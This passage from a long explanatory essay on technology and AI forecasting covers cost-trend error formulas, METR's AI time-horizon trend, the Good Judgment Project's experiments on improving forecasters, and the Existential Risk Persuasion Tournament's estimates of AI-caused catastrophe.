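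variance of the log error ≈ *s*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*).

Suppose *s* is 0.1, the forecaster has 20 years of data, and the natural log of cost has fallen by 0.1 a year. For a forecast ten years ahead, the variance is 0.01 × (10 + 100/20) = 0.15, so the standard deviation is about 0.387. The central forecast is e^(−1), or about 37% of today's cost. Multiplying and dividing that by e^0.387, or about 1.47, gives a one-standard-deviation range of about 25% to 54% of today's cost. The true cost should fall outside that range about a third of the time.

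Most of the error in short-range forecasts comes from future shocks. When a forecast looks further ahead than its data goes back, most of the error comes from an imprecise estimate of the trend. A forecaster predicting 20 years ahead from five years of data should therefore expect much larger errors than one with 40 years of data.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They used only six years of data for each forecast, which let them make 6,391 forecasts at horizons of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the horizon at about the rate the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The likely reason is that shocks are not independent, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. The table shows how doubling the squared errors changes the example above.

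| Horizon | Central forecast (share of today's cost) | Range from the simple formula | Range with squared errors doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 61% | 47–78% | 43–86% |
| 10 years | 37% | 25–54% | 21–64% |
| 20 years | 14% | 7–25% | 6–33% |

With the doubling, the two-standard-deviation range for the technology's cost in ten years is 12% to 110% of today's cost, so even a technology that has improved steadily for 20 years could plausibly cost slightly more a decade from now.

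Farmer and Lafond extended the formula to allow for linked shocks, and it then matched the observed errors well. However, they chose the strength of the link partly to get that match. The average link they estimated from the individual cost records was much weaker, too weak to explain the errors. They also found signs that progress tended to be slower than the trend implied beyond about 11 years, though few of their records were long enough to test this.

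The best evidence that trends persist is that Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors kept shrinking as they used more past data for each forecast, up to 16 yearly changes. If rates of improvement changed often, adding older data would eventually have made the forecasts worse.

The choice of technologies probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including crude oil, corn and nuclear power. A forecaster working decades ago wouldn't have known which ones to drop. Lafond and colleagues also warn of a strong sample bias, since much of the data came from earlier papers written to illustrate falling costs. The results apply best to products already on the market and getting cheaper.

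### Formulas against experts on energy costs

None of these backtests compared formulas with expert forecasts. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) made that comparison for six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. The expert forecasts came from elicitations, which are structured interviews or surveys in which specialists give a best guess and a range of possible costs. The researchers generated forecasts from four statistical methods, based on either Moore's law or Wright's law, using data up to various past years, and compared both kinds of forecast with actual costs in 2019.

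The formulas' ranges, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. According to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research center CMCC, the formulas' medians were also closer to the true cost for five of the six technologies. However, costs for five of the six fell faster than either the historical trend or the experts had suggested, so both sets of forecasts were too high.

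This fits other evidence that experts give ranges that are too narrow. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes reviews that found experts' technology forecasts often inaccurate and seriously overconfident. In an extreme case, a database of 1,100 expert forecasts cited in *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* pointed to a battery price of around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, which the market had already reached in 2024. Simple algorithms have also beaten individual forecasters in a tournament on existential risk.

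Still, the comparison by Meng and colleagues covers six technologies in one industry over at most ten years. The technologies' costs also move together, since a government that subsidizes wind power often subsidizes solar power too, so the results are weaker evidence than six independent successes would be. The researchers caution against concluding that formulas beat experts in most cases. A safer conclusion is that an expert who departs from a well-measured trend should have a specific reason and give a wider range than feels natural.

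### The length of tasks AI can complete

AI has no obvious equivalent of dollars per watt. Most AI tests report the percentage of questions answered correctly, so the trend has to flatten as scores approach 100%. In 2025, Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR), an organization that tests advanced AI systems, introduced a measure with no upper limit, which AI forecasters now often try to predict.

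METR first estimates how long a human expert takes to complete each task in a set. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) describes a version with 170 tasks, ranging from small pieces of software work to machine-learning research problems that take an expert about eight hours. METR then runs each AI model on the tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time an expert needs. The model's "50% time horizon" is the expert time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

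An AI model's chance of success on a task of length *t* is σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)), where *h* is the time horizon, *β* sets how steeply success falls with length, and σ is an S-shaped function that converts any number into a probability. With a one-hour horizon and a *β* of 1, a model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The horizon measures how long people need, and the model may finish much faster.

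METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled every seven months since 2019. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons had an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. METR predicted that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month.

A long forecast can be unreliable even when the trend fits past data well, because small errors in the growth rate compound. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of about 380 in five years, but if it doubles every ten months, it grows by a factor of 64. The data behind the trend that Ge and colleagues examined cover less than seven years, so under the error formula, uncertainty about the trend would contribute more to the variance of a ten-year forecast than all future shocks combined.

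It's also unclear whether the formula applies to METR's trend. Farmer and Lafond tested it on the cost of fairly well-defined products, while METR's measure depends on which tasks METR includes and how it times people. Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies had larger random shocks, so rapid progress alone is no reason to expect a predictable trend. The cost of DNA sequencing, which fell fastest, had yearly shocks about as large as its average yearly decline. METR's trend looks much smoother than that so far.

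### Has the growth stopped being exponential?

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that a sigmoid fits METR's data about as well as an exponential does. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first, grows fastest at its midpoint, and then levels off. They fitted one to the 15 models that METR had labeled state of the art, the latest of them released in November 2025. METR had reported that the midpoint would be far in the future, but Ge and colleagues estimated that it had already passed, on June 6, 2025.

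Ge and colleagues' sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but the comparison favors the sigmoid. They measured errors in the horizons themselves, which makes the few newest models count for far more than all the older ones, and they had fitted the sigmoid to minimize that same error. METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, which gives equal percentage errors the same weight for every model. The sigmoid also has an extra adjustable number, and neither group tested its curve on data it hadn't used for fitting. Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this and say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

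Later progress has not fit the simple sigmoid well. Such a curve levels off at twice its midpoint value, so it allowed for only one more doubling after June 2025. By late 2026, the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, up from a couple of hours in mid-2025, which is well over one doubling.

Their second argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that AI capability may be the product of separate technologies, each following its own S-curve. In their account, larger models and more data drove progress until those gains slowed around the end of 2024, and then training models to reason step by step took over. They prove that multiplying several staggered S-curves gives growth that looks roughly exponential until the last one passes its midpoint, after which the total levels off. Outside observers couldn't distinguish this from a true exponential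 until the breakthroughs stopped.

They estimated that reasoning would reach its midpoint in June 2026, and their forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026. Only results after that date can distinguish the two forecasts, and a few months of results cannot settle a question about the next decade. Measuring a horizon of days also requires tasks that take people days, and timing people on such tasks is slow and expensive.

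The older backtests are only indirect evidence on this. They suggest that assuming a trend will continue is a good default, since the cost trends they covered survived many changes in the underlying methods. But those researchers picked technologies that had kept improving, and Ge and colleagues ask whether AI will be one of them. Answering that requires judging whether another advance as large as reasoning is on the way, which we can't learn from a trend line.

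### An audit of the data behind AI forecasts

Some forecasters try to get around this by linking capability to its causes, especially training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. If capability rises predictably with compute, forecasters can use plans for new data centers to help predict future AI capability. This is the same idea as Wright's law, with compute in place of cumulative output.

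*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, August 2026) checked whether the public data could support such a forecast. Costa assembled records on 62 AI systems, of which 27 were closed and 35 were open-weight (anyone can download them). Only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Developers had published too little to estimate training compute for 19 of the closed systems, including all those released in 2026. None of the open-weight systems had a METR horizon. Costa selected the 62 systems himself, so the shares would differ in another sample, but a forecaster using public data would face the same missing data.

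He also found that 52 of the 71 measurements in his records that could inform a forecast came from METR. If METR's tasks happen to suit AI systems unusually well, all 52 will be too high, and collecting more measurements from METR will not reveal the problem.

METR has also changed its measure. Costa compared seven systems scored on both the original version and the revised one, Time Horizon 1.1. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.39. If that relationship holds generally, a doubling time of seven months on the old version becomes 5.8 months on the new one. Combining the two sets of scores without adjusting them would therefore make AI progress appear to speed up even if its pace hadn't changed.

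Seven systems are too few to measure this reliably. Costa estimates that it would take about 31 to reliably detect a 10% difference between the two versions. He thinks that forecasting is still possible, but that forecasters should state which version of a test they used and widen their ranges to allow for changes in the test. The error formula doesn't include this uncertainty, because it assumes that a dollar per watt means the same thing throughout.

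### What a trend line leaves out

Trend extrapolation requires past data. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of it, which excludes technologies that are less than ten years old or not yet invented. For new technologies, experts are often the only source of information.

*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a partial remedy for technologies that exist but have barely reached the market. Experts rate how complex a design is and how much it needs customizing for each site, and researchers then look up how fast costs fell for similar technologies. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the method gave cost ranges that overlapped with 83 to 100% of the actual costs. It still leaves a good deal to judgment. *The structure of technological learning* shows that forecasts for hydrogen production equipment can differ substantially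 even with the same learning rate, depending, for example, on whether manufacturers in one region learn from those in another.

A trend also doesn't show at what level a technology becomes seriously dangerous. Suppose the price of the benchtop machine for assembling virus genomes falls 10% a year in log terms, and the danger becomes serious once the price halves. The central forecast is that this will happen in about seven years. With the same noise and data as in the earlier example, the error is about three years either way. But if nobody knows whether the threshold is half of today's price or a quarter, the date could be another seven years later.

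This kind of ignorance matters less when the trend is faster. If AI time horizons keep doubling every seven months, someone who is wrong by a factor of four about the task length that matters will be wrong about the date by only 14 months. That helps only if the danger depends on task length. An AI system that can do a month of software work might still lack another skill it needs to carry out an attack, or people might misuse a much weaker system.

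These records are even less useful for predicting effects on society. METR's tasks come mostly from software, cybersecurity and machine learning, and an official can't tell from a longer time horizon on them whether attackers will benefit more than defenders, or how quickly companies will hand over decisions to AI systems. Those outcomes depend on what people do with the technology, and most of them have no series of past measurements to extrapolate.

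## Controlled experiments on improving forecasters

Forecasters must rely on judgment when there is no trend to extend, and the old records can't show what improves it. Since 2011, researchers have run randomized experiments with hundreds of forecasters at a time. Nearly all the questions concerned politics and economics and resolved within about a year, so the experiments are strong evidence about short-range forecasting but only indirect evidence about forecasting technology decades ahead.

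### The US intelligence tournament

In 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began a four-year forecasting tournament. Five university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities on questions IARPA chose, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012 and whether North Korea would test a nuclear device in early 2012. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won every year.

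The project also used the tournament to run experiments. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on the first two years, which covered 199 questions. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 days at most. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of tests. Most were American men, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. They chose which questions to answer and could change their answers until a question closed. The project paid them a small flat fee regardless of accuracy but ranked them on leaderboards.

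In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 2,246 people to 12 groups, one for each combination of three training options and four ways of working. Some people worked alone, and others worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts. A third set joined online teams of up to 25, where they shared news and criticized each other's reasoning, and the rest traded in a prediction market. In the second year, they kept the options that had worked best.

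The table gives average Brier scores from the second year, by when people made their forecasts. It uses Brier's original 0-to-2 scale.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

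### What the training taught and how much it helped

The training took about 45 minutes. One version, scenario training, taught people to imagine more possible futures, use decision trees and avoid predicting too much change. The other, probability training, taught them to start from base rates, average available estimates from polls, models and experts, and extend trends where the quantity allowed it. It also warned them against overconfidence and looking only for evidence that supported their existing views. Both versions improved accuracy in the first year. Probability training helped somewhat more, so the project kept it.

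For example, on September 1, 2011, forecasters had to estimate the chance of a deadly confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the share of past four-month periods with such a clash, and lowered their estimates as the weeks went by. If the risk is constant, a 20% chance over four months falls to about 11% with two months left.

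On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, about the same as forecasting a 15% chance throughout. Untrained people working alone scored 1.31, equivalent to forecasting about 19%. One such result is no reason to abandon base rates, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. But a method can improve the average score and still do worse when an unlikely event happens, which matters a great deal in forecasting disasters.

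On average, training helped. In the second year, trained people working alone scored about 8% better than untrained ones, in both the first and last weeks of a question. The project repeated the experiment in its third and fourth years, and over the four years the improvement for people working alone ranged from 6% to 12%. If a score improves by 10%, from 0.40 to 0.36, the typical gap between the stated probability and the outcome of a yes-or-no question shrinks from 45 percentage points to 42. Much of that gap is uncertainty that no training could remove.

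Training made less difference to people in teams. In the second year, trained teams did better than untrained teams midway through the time a question was open, slightly worse in the first week and equally well in the last week. Perhaps teammates were already correcting the errors that the training was meant to prevent.

Trained people might also have been more accurate because they tried harder. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, notes that trained people made more forecasts per question than untrained people, though not more forecasts overall. But Mellers and her coauthors found that training still predicted accuracy after they accounted for when people forecast and how often they updated.

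A later IARPA program, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, provides a better control group. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2019 trial with 398 questions that stayed open for 87 days on average. The researchers randomly assigned 547 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, either to about 30 minutes of training or to reading popular articles about forecasting that gave no advice on how to do it.

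After the training, the trained group was more accurate than the untrained group by 0.56 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person did better than about 71% of the untrained group. The researchers also compared accuracy before the training, to check whether the trained group had started out better. People who saw an animated version of the material outperformed those who saw a static version. The lessons covered both probability and how far to trust computer-generated forecasts, so we can't credit the whole effect to the kind of training that the Good Judgment Project used.

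An effect of 0.56 standard deviations can sound larger than it is, because it is measured against the variation among forecasters, not against a perfect forecast. In the Good Judgment Project's second year, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations amounted to a 12% better Brier score.

It is less clear which lesson improved the forecasts. In the tournament's fourth year, trained forecasters could tag their explanations with the principles they had used. According to Kokotajlo, only the use of comparison classes (sets of similar past cases) was significantly associated with better forecasts. This fits the advice to start from base rates, but people who think of base rates may be better forecasters anyway.

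Practice seems to improve forecasting less than one might hope. Accuracy rose during each year, but returning participants did not score significantly better than newcomers.

### Working in teams

Teams had a larger effect than training. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analyzed 743 people who took part in both of the first two years. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.30 with being in a team and 0.17 with training. Teams therefore accounted for about 9% of the variance in accuracy and training for about 3% (the squares of the correlations).

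The benefit of teams grew as the outcome approached. In the second year, during a question's first week, untrained people in teams scored 17% better than untrained people working alone, and by its last week they scored 38% better. This may be because teammates shared news, which is most useful shortly before an event. If so, teams would help less with a forecast for 2040, because little of today's news is relevant to it.

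Some of the team effect is also informal averaging, since team members could learn what others thought and adjust their own numbers. In the first year's experiment, people who worked alone but saw the spread of other forecasts did better than those who saw no other forecasts, and teams did better still, so discussion seems to help beyond showing people each other's numbers. But the teams also received extra instruction in explaining forecasts and criticizing them constructively, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of discussion.

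### The Delphi method

The teams' success is surprising if one believes the reasoning behind the Delphi method, the best-known procedure for getting forecasts from groups of experts. RAND developed it in the 1950s and 1960s to avoid the problems of ordinary meetings, in which a forceful person can sway everyone else and members may agree just to get along. The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* describes how it works:

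1. The organizers send each expert a questionnaire and ask for reasons along with the answers.
2. They summarize the answers and arguments without names and send the summary to everyone.
3. The experts may revise their answers, and the organizers circulate a new summary.
4. The process ends after a set number of rounds, or when the experts agree or stop changing their minds. The group's forecast is the median answer.

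Unlike the tournaments, Delphi began with long-range technology forecasts. A RAND study published in 1964 asked participants to list scientific breakthroughs they considered both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. The question mixed what participants wanted with what they expected, and a list of feasible breakthroughs is hard to score. Researchers still use Delphi, including in a 2026 study of AI risks.

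Answers are supposed to converge over the rounds, but convergence is weak evidence of accuracy, because an expert may move toward the median in response to a good argument or just because it is the median. According to the National Academies, some researchers also worry that the push for consensus suppresses valuable information. An expert who has noticed something everyone else missed will look like an outlier in the first round.

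The Good Judgment Project tested part of the Delphi method by showing people the anonymous spread of other forecasts. This helped, which supports the use of feedback, but open discussion in teams helped more. That suggests Delphi's inventors may have been too pessimistic about people talking to each other. The project did not test the full procedure, in which experts also see anonymous arguments. The result is also weak evidence for ordinary meetings, because the project's teams worked online, were taught how to disagree and saw their scores on a leaderboard, and few government committees do any of these things.

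### Superforecasters

At the end of the first year, the project took the five most accurate people from each of its 12 groups and put these 60 superforecasters, roughly the top 2%, into five elite teams. In the second year they beat every other group by a wide margin. This suggests they hadn't just been lucky, because lucky forecasters' scores should have fallen back toward the average. They were ahead even in the first week of a question, when they scored 0.25 and trained teams scored 0.40. Much of their advantage came from distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, though they were also better calibrated.

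Other evidence points to skill. Kokotajlo reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, compared with the roughly 2% expected from luck alone. He also quotes a finding from Tetlock's book that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

The second-year comparison still overstates the role of individual skill. The project put all 60 top performers in elite teams, so there was no group of equally good forecasters working alone. Superforecasters also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 for regular teams. Their lead reflects talent, effort and strong teammates, and these data don't show how much each contributed.

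The 2015 analysis by Mellers and colleagues avoids this problem by excluding the superforecasters. It identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, then tracked them over the remaining 174. The best group stayed more accurate for the full two years, by just over half a standard deviation on average. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the same people did well across questions, was 0.88, whereas it would be near zero if accuracy were a matter of luck.

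Part of that consistency may come from the experiment itself, because the people it placed in teams kept that advantage throughout. But people who did well on reasoning and political knowledge tests before forecasting were also more accurate, with a correlation of about 0.22 for each, which luck can't explain. The correlation with one reasoning test fell from 0.22 in the first 50 questions to 0.10 in the last 50, so able people may have had a larger advantage before everyone had practiced.

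Superforecasters' fine distinctions between probabilities also made their forecasts more accurate. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that superforecasters' average Brier score became 6% worse when researchers rounded forecasts to the seven categories that US intelligence analysts use, such as "unlikely" and "very likely". The average score of untrained individuals became only 0.5% worse. The 10% steps in Tetlock's 1988 and 1997 surveys may therefore have hidden some of what the best forecasters knew.

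### Combining forecasts step by step

The Good Judgment Project's official entries in the tournament combined many people's forecasts. Suppose three people put the probability of an event at 50%, 67% and 80%. The simplest way to combine their forecasts is to take the median, which is 67%.

The project's most successful formula did more. It gave more weight to people with a good record or who put in more effort, and less weight to old forecasts. Say all three forecasts are recent but the person who said 80% has been the most accurate, so that person counts twice. The formula averages the logarithms of the odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds:

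(1 × 2 × 4 × 4)^(1/4) ≈ 2.38, or a probability of about 70%.

The last step, called extremizing, pushes the result away from 50% by raising the odds to a power. With a power of 2, the odds become 2.38² ≈ 5.66, a probability of about 85%.

Averaged forecasts are extremized because each person knows only part of the evidence and stays closer to 50% to allow for what they don't know. Suppose two people start at even odds, and each learns a different, independent fact that doubles the odds of the event. Each says 2 to 1, so their average is also 2 to 1, but someone who knew both facts would say 4 to 1. If both had learned the same fact, 2 to 1 would be right and extremizing would make the forecast worse.

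Extremizing can therefore help or hurt, depending on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. If the event happens, the extremized forecast of 85% scores 0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better, compared with 0.11 for the median. If the event does not happen, it scores 0.72 and the median scores 0.44. If the true chance was 70%, moving to 85% worsens the score by about 0.02 per question on average.

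The project chose the power using past questions, and the best choice can change. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, the most accurate formula used by Benjamin and colleagues extremized less than its rivals. It moved forecasts toward the middle at the start of the season and slightly outward by the end. The team found that complicated formulas usually did worse than simple ones because there were too few resolved questions to tune them. That problem would be far worse for ten-year forecasts, and in Tetlock's 25-year data the plain average did slightly better than a more complicated formula.

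The formula's effect is also easy to overstate. In a 2019 chapter, Mellers and colleagues report that it beat the simple average of a control group's forecasts by as much as 60%. But it was applied to a different group of forecasters, who also had the benefit of training, teams and, after the first year, superforecasters. Benjamin and colleagues came closer to isolating what a formula contributes by applying their own to a separate control group's forecasts. It would have improved on the best existing method's score of 0.34 for that group by about 0.01, or roughly 3%.

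Choosing whom to include can matter as much as the formula for combining their forecasts. In a simulation with the same data, Benjamin and colleagues dropped the least accurate people each time a batch of questions closed. The combined forecast's score improved from 0.397 to 0.376 (lower is better), using only 61% of the forecasts. Dropping a similar share of forecasts at random made the score slightly worse.

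### Prediction markets and polls

A prediction market combines forecasts through trading. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 70 cents suggests that traders think the chance is about 70%. People who believe the price is wrong can profit by correcting it. In a prediction poll, people state their probabilities and the organizers combine them.

The Good Judgment Project's results don't settle whether polls or markets forecast better. Tetlock's book, as quoted by Kokotajlo, says that ordinary teams beat the average of the crowd by about 10%, markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%, and teams of superforecasters beat markets by 15 to 30%. If the crowd's Brier score were 100, ordinary teams would score 90, markets 72, and superforecaster teams between 50 and 61. The last comparison isn't a fair test of polls against markets, because the superforecasters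 had been chosen for their accuracy.

The accuracy of a poll depends heavily on how its organizers combine the answers. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of such studies, concludes that polls generally outperform markets. It uses this finding to correct a popular claim that amateur forecasters beat professional intelligence analysts, who had access to classified information, by 30%. That figure compares the amateurs' poll answers, combined using the project's best formula, with the results of a market among analysts that seems to have had little trading. The amateurs' own market did about as well as the analysts' market. This is impressive for people without classified information, but it doesn't show that they were better forecasters.

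Markets have another problem with long-range forecasts. Buying a contract on an event in 2040 ties up money until then, so a trader who thinks the price is slightly wrong has little reason to correct it.

### Learning, selecting and averaging

The three ways an organization can get more accurate forecasts are teaching its forecasters, picking better ones and combining their answers better. Only teaching improves individual forecasters. For example, a ministry that replaced its panel with superforecasters would get better forecasts without improving anyone's skill.

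Training produced the best-established gain in these experiments, but not the largest. During the first week of questions in the second year, it improved the scores of people working alone by 0.04. The gap between trained teams and superforecasters was 0.15, though that includes the effects of hard work and elite teams. Teamwork improved people's forecasts while they were on a team, but the researchers did not test whether they remained better after leaving.

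There is good evidence that people can learn to forecast somewhat better over a few months, and stronger evidence that organizations can obtain much better forecasts over the same period. The rest of the question depends on how much of these gains remains at longer horizons.

### From a hundred days to ten years

Ten years is about 36 times as long as the average Good Judgment Project question stayed open. In the 2015 analysis, the same people tended to do well on short, medium and long questions, which is encouraging, but "long" meant about a year. Kokotajlo cautions that the results don't directly show whether anyone can predict the developments in advanced AI that interest him, or whether base rates would help much in predicting them.

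Forecasters also got unusually good feedback. The project recalculated everyone's Brier score each time a question closed, so forecasters could see within weeks whether they were too confident. People making ten-year forecasts can't get feedback that quickly. The organizers also needed the scores to identify superforecasters and to set the weights in their formula. For long-range questions, they would have to use scores from short-range questions and assume that the same people are good at both.

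Tetlock's older data give some reason to doubt that assumption. Specialists did better on 25-year nuclear questions, while the tournament's best forecasters were mostly well-read generalists who updated often. Frequent updating is more useful to an official who can adjust a policy every year than to one who must decide now whether to build a laboratory that will take a decade to finish.

The questions also differed in kind. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition included some on science and health, but these were about things like the number of earthquakes or flu cases, for which there is plenty of past data. Neither tournament tested whether people can judge if an invention will work. Kokotajlo also notes that IARPA chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. The tournaments therefore provide little evidence about whether the training helps people tell a 1% risk of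 disaster from a 0.1% risk.

Some of the lessons probably still apply to longer-range forecasts. The training reduced overconfidence, which was a problem for Kahn and Wiener in 1967 and for energy experts more recently. Its advice to extend trends and average estimates also fits the cost backtests and Tetlock's 25-year data. It is therefore reasonable to expect modestly better calibration at ten years, but there is much less reason to expect superforecasters' large lead to last that long.

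Researchers could test this without waiting a decade for the first results. They could train a randomly chosen half of a large group, then ask everyone for forecasts about technology one, three, five and ten years ahead. If training improved accuracy at one year but barely at three, there would be little reason to expect it to help at ten.

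## Tournaments and structured debates about existential risk

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which resembles this experiment but without the randomized training. The same people made forecasts about 2024, 2030, 2050 and 2100, so researchers will eventually be able to see whether those who were accurate two years ahead were also accurate eight and 28 years ahead.

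The organizers mainly wanted better estimates of existential risk. Many people were citing a table in *The Precipice*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, but its figures were one person's judgments. After COVID-19 appeared, some people claimed to have foreseen such a pandemic. Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger looked for a systematic survey of a large group about such risks and couldn't find one, so in 2021 they applied for a grant to run their own.

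### How the tournament worked

About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters. The rest were domain experts, mostly people who worked on AI, biological risks, nuclear weapons or climate change. Karger described the four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast:

1. Each person made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions online and revised their forecasts.
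3. The organizers merged the superforecaster teams with expert teams, which argued and revised again.
4. Each team read other teams' forecasts and explanations, and its members could revise one last time.

All participants had to answer the questions about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. They also had to explain their answers, and together they wrote more than five million words. The organizers spent about six months on definitions because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to human extinction.

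The organizers set money aside to reward accuracy under a proper scoring rule on questions due to resolve in 2024 or 2030. A bonus payable in 2100 wouldn't motivate anyone, so for the longest-range questions they asked people for their own probabilities without rewarding accuracy, and separately rewarded them for predicting what superforecasters and experts would say. They also gave cash prizes to people whose explanations their teammates found most useful.

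### The forecasts for 2100

The organizers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The table combines median forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* with figures Karger gave in the interview. In the AI and nuclear rows, the experts specialize in that row's subject.

| Outcome by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
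|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | About the same |

The two groups' forecasts of extinction caused by AI differ by less than three percentage points, but the experts' figure is eight times the other group's. The ratio matters more than the difference to anyone who multiplies the probability by the size of the loss. According to Rodriguez and Harris, Matt Clancy's results in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used.

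Karger takes the two groups' agreement about natural causes as evidence that experts do not exaggerate all small risks. The groups gave nearly the same answer for asteroid impacts, which have a known base rate, but disagreed about risks for which no base rate was known.

They disagreed less about AI technology than about its effects. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, defined by the organizers' long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. But AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2 to 3%. In the discussions, people who worried less about AI tended to expect that progress would slow, researchers would learn to make AI systems act on human values, or governments and companies would hold back dangerous systems.

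People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. They may just have been pessimists, or they may have thought that advanced AI would make the other two dangers worse or that society is fragile. Karger doesn't think the data are enough to tell these explanations apart.

Neither group was a representative sample. The organizers chose the experts from about 500 applicants, many of whom had heard about the project through professional networks. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as a priority. But Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy to join. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so the superforecasters who joined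 may have been more worried than most superforecasters.

### What four months of argument changed

The groups changed their forecasts very little. The experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

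Even that shift may not have come from persuasion. Karger notes that people were paying more attention to AI safety during those months, which could have reassured the experts. Also, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the experts who left were more worried, the median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Karger thinks the people who left were unlikely to have moved much, but he calls the dropout a big problem for measuring changes in belief.

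The quality of the debate varied. In some exchanges, an expert would cite Ord's estimates, and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. In others, someone pointed out a fact that a teammate had overlooked, and the teammate revised their forecast. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement complained about the format. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for replies from teammates, who were mostly anonymous usernames.

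Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a psychological explanation. People who carefully weighed each new piece of evidence should have moved closer together, but people who look for evidence that supports what they already think might not, especially when nobody can check their forecasts for decades. In support of this, the researchers found that people who strongly believed in AI risk made unusually extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and overestimated how worried other people were about AI in the long run.

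This pattern has another possible explanation. Someone who believes that AI will become dangerous only after it passes a certain level of ability, and that the years before then will look fairly ordinary, would also make normal short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones. The overestimates of other people's worry are better evidence of bias, because people can be wrong about their teammates' opinions regardless of what happens with AI.

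### How a list of examples changed the public's answers

The organizers also surveyed several hundred members of the public through an online platform. The respondents' median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both estimates were between those of the experts and the superforecasters.

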